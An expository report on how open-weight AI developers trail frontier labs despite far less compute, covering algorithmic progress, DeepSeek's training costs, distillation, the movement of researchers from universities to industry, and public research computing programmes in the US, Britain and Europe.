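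Missing information about data makes a company's test results hard to check. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so an outsider can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized questions. New private tests help, but someone has to write them, keep them secret and pay to run them. Only five of the companies disclosed how they give outside researchers free access to their models.

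Such tests also show what a model does but not how it works inside. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires the weights. Researchers who want to examine a closed model's internal calculations need the company's permission. Otherwise they must study an open model and hope that the closed one works the same way.

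## Catching up with less computing power

The companies behind the best open-weight models trail the closed developers by only a few months, although they have far less to spend. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Smaller developers can stay this close partly because any given result gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, better methods need less computation, and smaller developers can learn from what the leaders have already built.

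### How fast a fixed result gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Nearly all the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the rated performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but only at the price Google pays its manufacturers.

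Better methods have saved more than better chips have. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and token counts for more every year, as if the developer had used a larger model and more text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% range of five to 14 months), roughly a threefold gain a year.

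Their formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any moment, which is false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho mentions an objection that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower for this reason. Ho's best guess in February 2026, which also covers post-training, was still a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

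Other estimates vary just as widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each score with the least training compute, and finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studies the cost of using models instead of training them, and attributes a gain of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

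The high estimates partly reflect help from the leaders' models. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction, but it excludes the compute used to train BERT. Threefold a year is a more cautious estimate for methods that don't need a stronger model to learn from.

### Why the leader gains as well

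*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of these savings. The access effect is that more groups can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU.

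The performance effect benefits every developer, including the leader. Suppose one developer can afford 10 units of compute and another can afford 1. If a new method makes each unit three times as useful, they have the equivalent of 30 and 3. The smaller developer can now do things it could not do before, but it still has only a tenth of the larger developer's effective compute.

The ratio would stay at ten only if both developers increased their spending at the same rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. Together with cheaper chips, that produces the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute. With a threefold yearly gain from better methods, the leader's effective compute (its compute multiplied by efficiency gains) grows about 15-fold a year. The effective compute of a group with a fixed budget grows only about 4.5-fold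 a year, through cheaper chips and better methods. After five years, that group could match a $100 million training run for less than $60,000, but the leader's advantage in effective compute would have more than tripled every year.

Even that estimate is optimistic for small groups, because experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that new methods have helped large training runs far more than small ones.

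Developers with less computing power can catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending can barely improve it. In direct competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, even a tiny lead can be worth a great deal, and Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields.

### What a four-month lag implies

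These growth rates make it possible to convert a gap in compute into a delay:

lag in months = 12 × ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

With 15-fold annual growth, a tenfold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 15, or about ten months. Epoch AI measured a lag of only about four months for open-weight models, which by the same formula implies a gap of 15^(4/12), or about 2.5-fold. If the followers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, something else must make up the remaining factor of about four.

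The answer depends on how fast methods improve, which nobody knows well. The table holds compute growth at fivefold a year and varies the gain from methods across Ho's range.

| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay from a tenfold gap | Gap implied by a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 12 months | 2.2-fold |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 10 months | 2.5-fold |
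| 10-fold | 50-fold | 7 months | 3.7-fold |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 5 months | 6.3-fold |

At the top of the range, the calculation leaves little unexplained. It also assumes that performance depends only on effective compute, that leaders and followers have equally good methods, and that the gap has stayed at tenfold. The tenfold figure describes whole companies' spending, and the gap between their training runs may differ.

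The measured lag could be wrong too. On private benchmarks, open models trail by eight to ten months, which implies a six- to tenfold gap at 15-fold annual growth. If private benchmarks are fairer, much of the followers' unexplained success comes from doing well on public test questions.

### What DeepSeek saved

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer that got close to the leaders cheaply. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $5.576 million. Meta used 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed comparably to V3 or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

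Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, divided into groups called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters therefore work on any one token, and the rule of thumb gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta's model used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek also saved computing power by calculating with less precise numbers. It trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which improved the model's results.

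The reported figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's design and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had found a design that needed less computing power but still followed the known scaling laws.

The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training, though many people took it as the cost of developing the model. According to DeepSeek's report, the figure excludes earlier research and the experiments on designs, methods and data. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute spending at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, that spending would have totaled about $25 million to $45 million. This is a guess, and it leaves out salaries.

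Such accounts can omit a lot of computing, as the post-training figure shows. DeepSeek lists 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that in one stage of Olmo 3's post-training, when Ai2 taught the model from example answers, it tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Choosing the learning rate for that stage therefore took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. The formula would predict a delay of ten months, but R1 beat several of o1-preview's scores little more than four months after o1-preview's release. Reasoning was a new technique, so a follower could make unusually fast progress once OpenAI had shown that it worked.

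Leading labs can also train models with relatively little computing power. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, fewer than for V3. OpenAI had enough computing power for both that run and GPT-4.5, which took at least 86 million GPU-hours by Epoch AI's estimates.

DeepSeek has since used some of the computing power it saved to train at a larger scale. Its V4-Pro model, released in April 2026, uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to Kili Technology, a data company. Pre-training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3. At its usual rate, frontier training compute would have grown more than eightfold in the 16 months between the two models, so DeepSeek was falling further behind in scale. Even so, Willison notes that DeepSeek put its lag at only three to six months. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on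 Chinese technology, argues in *DeepSeek V4* that the gap feels longer.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model from September that scored 74.2% on a software engineering benchmark, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of 0.2 points on one test is at best a tie, and the best models had already improved by then. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index that month. Still, a small model doing this well on a practical task is strong evidence for the access effect.

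### Innovation, copying and distillation

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each approach would narrow the gap only if it helped the followers more than the leaders.

Ho doubts that followers will innovate faster than leaders. A shortage of compute pushes researchers to use it more efficiently, and they lose less when a risky idea fails on a small training run. But leaders can run more experiments and pay staff more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most of the biggest advances in language models, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

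Followers can copy a leader's work quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Leaders also learn methods from followers' papers.

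Distillation favours the followers more clearly, because they have a stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek tested distillation by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token.

| Model | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
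| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, though MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. By the cost formula, eight H100s could train a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens in about 17 hours, for $270. Almost any university could therefore afford useful reasoning research, provided it already had R1's answers and an open model to start from.

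Ho tentatively concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. All three routes together probably do not offset a tenfold gap. This fits the lag calculation fairly well, since a fourfold saving would shrink a tenfold gap to 2.5-fold. The agreement is only suggestive because both numbers are rough.

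A follower that relies on distillation also depends on the leader. A leader such as OpenAI or Anthropic can keep its best model private or sell it only to chosen customers. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tasks their developers targeted, especially when they must recall many facts. To reason well across many kinds of tasks, a model still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower must pay for.

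### Whether small budgets converge on the best models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a more optimistic argument. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader who starts at the same level and raises spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both get 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better methods make each FLOP 2.8 times as useful. Loss follows a Chinchilla-style curve:

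L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is now effective compute. The difference between the developers' losses after t years is

A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

Here A is 1,070 and C₀ is the starting compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. Both terms shrink towards zero, so their difference eventually does too. The leader's term shrinks faster at first, which opens a gap. Later the leader has almost no removable loss left, and the meek developer catches up.

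| Years | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's | Removable loss, meek developer | Removable loss, leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. With the smaller exponent from Kaplan's group, it would peak after about ten. The scenario in the last row is impossible because the leader would have to spend more than $100 trillion on a training run, about as much as the world produces in a year. Leaders will have to slow their spending growth long before then, which would help the meek developer.

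The arithmetic is sound, but its relevance depends on whether people care about the difference in loss or the ratio. Measured as a ratio, the leader's advantage never stops growing. In the table, the leader's removable loss is half the meek developer's after three years, a seventh after ten and a fiftieth after 20.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by the same research group, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

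The length of task a model can finish is an example of an unlimited measure. Suppose a task has n steps, the model fails each one with probability ε, and a user accepts a 50% chance of success overall. The longest task the model can manage is then about

n ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

If steps fail independently, a model that fails 1% of them has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that fails 0.1% has the same chance at about 690 steps. If their failure rates fall to 0.1% and 0.001%, the difference in success per step shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to less than 0.1, but the difference in task length grows from about 620 steps to more than 68,000. The gap between the models would therefore seem smaller to someone who checks an AI agent's code every few hours, but larger to someone who wants it to work alone for a month.

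The measurements are also mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But those prices are for using models, many of which come from developers with large training budgets. When the researchers compared models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they call the data inconclusive.

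Their assumption about how quickly methods improve favors small developers. In the group's later experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods improved only about twentyfold from 2012 to 2023, or 1.3-fold a year instead of the assumed 2.8-fold. At that rate, the meek developer's removable loss would halve about every seven years instead of every three. A $1,000 run is much larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the actual halving time is probably between three and seven years.

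Groups with less computing power therefore seem likely to catch up on tasks that a model can do nearly perfectly, such as labelling images or transcribing speech. Researchers who use models for such tasks will have less and less need for a frontier budget. The argument is much weaker for research itself, where performance has no natural upper limit and the group that solves a problem first gets most of the credit.

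### What a small group can pre-train

A group that needs only a capable model can usually download one. In 2025 the best open models that fit on a single consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Researchers need to pre-train their own model when they want to test how changes to its design or training data affect it.

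Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues found in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) that four GPUs are enough to reproduce Pythia-1B in 18 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $3,500.

Another way to work at a larger scale is to continue pre-training someone else's model. Singapore's SEA-LION project used eight H100s to train Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 200 billion more tokens to improve it in Southeast Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 1,350 GPU-hours for this, but that would require each chip to run at more than twice its rated speed. A run of 1,350 hours on all eight chips, or 56 days, is much more plausible.

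| Project | Hardware and time | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Distil R1 into a 7-billion-parameter model (estimate) | 8 H100s, 17 hours | $270 |
| Reproduce Pythia-1B | 4 GPUs, 18 days | $3,500 |
| Continue training Gemma 9B | 8 H100s, about 56 days | $22,000 |
| Train Olmo 3 32B | 1,024 H100s, about 56 days | $2.75 million |
| Train DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s, about 57 days | $5.6 million |

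An ordinary research grant could pay for any of the first three. Like DeepSeek's figure, these costs cover only the runs that worked. Khandelwal and colleagues used the original developers' training settings for Pythia, so they did not have to search for good ones. A group testing a new design would need to find its own settings and probably have to train the model several times.

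## Online education and the pull of the large labs on researchers

An ordinary grant can pay for several useful training runs, but somebody has to know how to do them. Until about 2011, most people who wanted to learn needed a place in one of the few departments that taught machine learning well. Supporters of free online courses argue that this barrier has largely gone, because anyone with a computer and an internet connection can now learn to train a neural network. If they are right, good ideas should come from more places, and a few rich groups should find it harder to stay ahead.

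### What free courses offer

In autumn 2011, Stanford opened three computing courses to anyone online. About 160,000 people signed up for Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig's introduction to AI, and about 100,000 for Andrew Ng's machine learning course. Ng and Daphne Koller founded Coursera the next year to offer courses from many universities, and Ng added a deep learning series in 2017. The fast.ai course, which Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas started in 2016, teaches deep learning to people who can program but know little advanced mathematics. Stanford and other universities have also put recorded lectures on YouTube.

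Community schools add personal contact that is hard to get from recorded lectures. The Deep Learning Indaba, a week of teaching and research talks for Africans who work on machine learning, first met in Johannesburg in 2017 with about 300 people. Participants can find collaborators there and ask an experienced researcher whether an idea is worth pursuing.

Learners can also get a little free computing power from Google's Colab, public since 2017, which lets people write code in a web page and run it on Google's machines. Its free GPU has usually been a T4, an older chip with about a fifteenth of an H100's speed, and a session lasts 12 hours at most. At 35% utilisation, a full session provides about 10¹⁸ FLOP, twice what was needed to train AlexNet. A learner can therefore repeat the experiment that started the deep learning boom, but would need about a thousand sessions to reach 10²¹ FLOP,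 the level at which models begin to score above chance on Marin's benchmarks.

### Who benefits from them

Most people who sign up for a free online course don't finish it. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) studied the online courses that Harvard and MIT ran from 2012 to 2018. In the last of those years, about 3% of all participants completed their course, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. Growth in participation came almost entirely from the world's richest countries. *Democratizing Education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) found that American participants in 68 such courses tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American. Participants with more resources were also more likely to earn a certificate.

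A course with a low completion rate can still reach many people, since 3% of 100,000 is 3,000. The learners' backgrounds are a bigger problem for the claim, because they suggest that free courses mostly help people who already had good access to education. However, both studies covered courses on all subjects, and neither tracked whether learners later published a paper or got a research job. The studies therefore don't show whether a small number of people from poorer places became researchers because of a free course, which is what the claim about research depends on.

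Degree counts give a partial view of how far training has spread. Stanford HAI lists the American universities that awarded the most degrees in AI-related software subjects in 2024. Three of the top five for bachelor's degrees teach mostly online: the University of Maryland Global Campus, Western Governors University and Southern New Hampshire University. Georgia Tech, which runs a large low-cost online master's programme, awarded the most master's degrees. None of the three online institutions is in the top ten for doctorates, which consists of well-known research universities such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. These are paid degrees in a broad group of subjects that includes ordinary programming, but they suggest that online teaching has widened access to technical skills more than to research training.

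Places for research training have also become harder to get. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers computing departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. At the 63 departments with complete records, applications rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, mostly from abroad, while the number of students starting a computer science doctorate in 2025 was 15% lower than a year earlier. The number of applicants may have grown less, since one person can apply to many departments. Free courses can prepare people for a doctorate, but they don't increase the number of places at universities.

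### More skilled people and the same number of chips

Courses teach people to use GPUs but don't supply many. The main objection to relying on them is that more skilled people can make the owners of GPUs better off. Suppose courses doubled the number of competent researchers while the amount of compute stayed the same. In the production function used earlier for research effort (F), the gain from one more unit of compute (K) is proportional to (F/K)^(1/σ), and the gain from one more researcher (L) to (F/L)^(1/σ). With equal weights and equal starting amounts, the doubling has these effects:

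| σ | Value of one more unit of compute | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | +16% | −11% |
| 1 | +41% | −29% |
| 0.5 (complements) | +78% | −56% |

Chip owners gain in every row, even when researchers can largely make up for missing compute. They gain most when researchers and compute are complements, which is the harder case to rule out with existing estimates. Adding researchers still increases total research, so the objection is about who benefits and is not a reason to teach fewer people.

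The usual reply is that skilled people no longer need to supply all the compute themselves, since they can adapt an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars. The formula leaves this out because it counts only the compute that a group buys or rents. The reply holds for studying or adapting finished models, but not for testing a new pre-training method at 10²³ FLOP.

The formula also treats all researchers as interchangeable. If courses had made the best researchers plentiful, companies should have been able to pay them less, other things being equal. Companies now pay them far more, partly because demand has also grown.

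### Researchers who leave universities

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched publication records with American payroll data to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. They counted anyone who had published a paper and worked mainly on AI or a related subject, including many doctoral students. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, so most of the shift of researchers toward industry is not visible in paper counts.

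The share of researchers who left universities for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Younger researchers left more often, and after 2017 they increasingly went to large, old companies, while moves to smaller or newer ones stayed flat. Some of those who left must have been students taking jobs after finishing their doctorates. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry within five years.

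Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to a company with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry wrote about 64% fewer papers a year and earned 63% more than those who stayed in academia. They also received more than six times as many patents, but the base was low, and their chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. Comparing them with other movers is better than comparing them with people who stayed put, but researchers who had already lost interest in publishing may have been more likely to choose companies.

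Publishing a good paper seems to make a researcher easier for companies to find. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. They estimate that such moves reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. That is a tiny fraction of all AI publications, but they would have come from people who had done well at a selective conference. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, find that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry, and that their later papers tend to be less novel. Companies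 may keep the most novel work private, so the drop in novelty doesn't prove that the researchers had fewer new ideas.

If online courses teach deep learning to more people, some of those people will publish, and the large firms will hire some of them. Education can therefore become more widely available while research becomes more concentrated in those firms.

Departures also affect students who stay. Between 2004 and 2018, 211 AI professors left North American universities, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found start-ups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, citing a study by Gofman and Jin. Gofman and Jin (2021) found that the departures harmed start-ups founded by students, most likely because the founders had learned less about AI. If free courses could fully replace professors, losing a professor should have mattered less. However, the study measures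 start-ups, not research, and the period it covers begins seven years before the first large online courses, so it is only indirect evidence that students still need professors.

### Pay and compute as reasons to leave

In 2001, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year and the top 1% in universities $301,000. By 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000. Adjusted for inflation, the gap had grown fivefold, to about $1.5 million. Akcigit and colleagues think the industry figure is too low, because payroll data omit gains on shares that employees still hold.

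Offers have since become much larger. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes new graduates with no professional experience receiving offers once reserved for directors and executives. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, enough to buy ten clusters like the one Harvard is considering. For more ordinary pay, *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) gives $113,000 for an average American computer science professor and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta.

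Many of those who leave, or who watch colleagues leave, also mention compute. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, wanted the data, compute and budget to do safety research on frontier models, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The article also cites The Atlantic's rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 reports that Joey Gonzalez, also at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who have joined laboratories on leave to stay there. Gonzalez said that people with access to industry's resources would find it very hard to return to working with graduate students who have little equipment. Sanmi Koyejo left Stanford for Meta in July 2026. A doctoral student supervised by Koyejo had developed one of the open Marin models.

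Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, said that compute, data and the prospect of stock-market listings attract faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). The data may be less useful than outsiders expect. In Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, says the kind of internal data companies share is of limited help in predicting job losses.

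Professors' stated reasons for leaving are weak evidence of how much compute matters. They may be more comfortable telling colleagues they left for GPUs than for a salary three times as large, and the same employers usually offer both. Akcigit and colleagues link the departures to the cost of modern AI research, and the timing fits, but they did not test the effect of compute separately from that of pay. A good test would be whether professors who receive a large allocation of computing time are less likely to leave than similar professors who don't.

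### Where new PhDs go

Data on new graduates complicate the picture of a growing exodus. Stanford HAI writes in the summary of its 2026 report that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, that the share going to industry stayed flat, and that all the growth went to academia. The chart in the same report gives these numbers:

| First job | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
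|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 | +8 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 | +66 |
| Government | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Total | 362 | 442 | +80 |

The number of new PhDs going to industry was nearly flat, but industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. Academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. With the correction, the move towards academia looks stronger than the summary suggests, though companies still hired about twice as many new PhDs as universities did.

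The move back to universities may already have reversed. The Computing Research Association has since published another year of the Taulbee Survey, the source of Stanford HAI's figures. Among new American PhDs in all computing subjects, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% from 2024 to 2025. These figures cover all of computing, and although AI is its largest specialty, new AI PhDs may have behaved differently. The survey also lacks employment information for more than a quarter of the 2025 graduates, enough to account for a change of this size if many of them took academic jobs. The record is too short to support either a lasting return to universities or a worsening loss of researchers to industry.

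### Researchers who choose to stay

Some people are trying to slow the departures. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is encouraging academics to publish open research as frontier companies disclose less, according to Bratton in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*.

Chandar and Frazier wrote about their own decision in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, which appeared in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, in September 2026. They work at Stanford and the University of Texas, and colleagues at both have left for AI companies. They call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower" and warn that society could lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the laboratories build. Both turned down such jobs, which shows that better resources don't persuade everyone, though two cases can't establish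 how common the choice is.

Chandar and Frazier also point out that staff at the large labs use models months before the public can. Neither an online course nor a larger university cluster would give academics that early access.

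## Public and shared computing for researchers

A researcher who stays at a university can still get time on a computer far larger than any department could buy. Governments have long funded shared supercomputers for physics and climate science, and several now buy GPUs for AI as well. They allocate time by merit, or partly by lottery.

### How a shared computer works

One or more governments pay for a shared machine, a university or national centre runs it, and researchers apply for time. A successful applicant gets an account with a balance of GPU-hours. Running 64 GPUs for a day uses 1,536 GPU-hours. The user writes a short script specifying how many GPUs a job needs and for how long, and scheduling software starts the job when enough GPUs are free.

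The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* describes some of the work involved in using Zenith, a new machine with eight AMD chips in each server. Even a ten-minute test uses up GPU-hours. Users install their own Python packages, and one standard tool for starting training jobs currently works on only a single server, so users who need more servers have to start their jobs another way. A doctoral student working alone could spend days on problems that an experienced engineer would solve quickly.

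Britain's Gateway grant for newcomers and small tests provides 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UKRI, the national research funding agency. That equals four or five GPUs running continuously, about what a typical academic group already has. But the grant's GPUs are fast, and the group can use many at once, such as 64 for six and a half days. Renting the same time at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $20,000. The grant includes no money, so the group must pay salaries from other funds.

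For bigger projects, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months. The table shows these grants as training compute, assuming the H100's speed and 35% utilisation.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | Training compute | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway grant | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 6 comparisons of 3-billion-parameter models |
| Smallest large grant | 50,000 | 6 × 10²² | 31 comparisons of the same kind |
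| Largest grant | 1.4 million | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 8 comparisons of 29-billion-parameter models |
| All of Isambard-AI, Britain's largest AI machine, for a year | 48 million | 6 × 10²⁵ | Nearly 3 comparisons of 290-billion-parameter models |
| Grok 4's training run (estimate) | 400 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | One frontier model of 2025 |

The largest grant would be just enough to repeat the main Olmo 3 run once. It would also let a university group run comparisons too large for eight H100s. Neither grant is for running a service indefinitely, and the government may pause large projects for urgent national needs.

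### The American programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. NAIRR mainly shares other organisations' resources, connecting researchers with computing time, data and models from federal agencies, universities and companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). NSF counts more than 25 private partners and over 800 research projects. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, puts the number of research teams and educators at about 900 in the first two and a half years.

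The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to turn it into a permanent programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a single application portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing. The award is $7 million a year, enough to rent only about 400 H100s year-round if the centre spent it on nothing else. In 2023 a federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a full NAIRR, including its computing.

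NAIRR therefore has no fixed number of chips. Bruch reports that Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, expects NAIRR users to do their large-scale work on a national facility that the centre leads. The facility's main computer, Horizon, was planned to have about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Researchers in other sciences will also use it.

### The British programme

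The £250 million first stage of Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) paid for two supercomputers. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, whose GPUs have the same rated speed as the H100, and Dawn in Cambridge had 1,024 Intel GPUs. Zenith replaced Dawn on the Gateway route in October 2026. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the £36 million upgrade was meant to increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold.

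A staff member quickly reviews each Gateway application and places it in one of three tiers. Every two weeks the programme shares out the available time, starting with the top tier. It gives priority to people who have never used AIRR and draws lots when there isn't enough for everyone. Successful applicants can expect access about a month after applying.

For the large grants, applicants judge one another. Each reviews up to five proposals from a separate pool, so a harsh score cannot improve the reviewer's own chances, and anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified. A lottery again decides some cases. But applicants must show that they have used GPUs before and that their project fits the government's priorities, such as fusion energy or medical research. A theorist with an unfashionable idea about neural networks would have to present it as a contribution to "AI for scientific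 discovery".

The government published its first evaluation of the programme in November 2026. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects, and that the consultants who carried out the evaluation called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Capacity was sufficient during the period they studied, but they saw signs that it was beginning to run short, partly because a government-backed venture fund now gives start-ups time on the machines.

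### The European AI factories

EuroHPC JU, a body set up by the European Union, 37 participating states and private members, buys and runs supercomputers across Europe. Its *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 AI factories, which combine a supercomputer with data, training and technical help, and 13 smaller "antennas" that give other countries access. They have mobilised €2.6 billion, part of about €10 billion for supercomputing and AI factories from 2021 to 2027. The largest factories should each have around 25,000 advanced chips.

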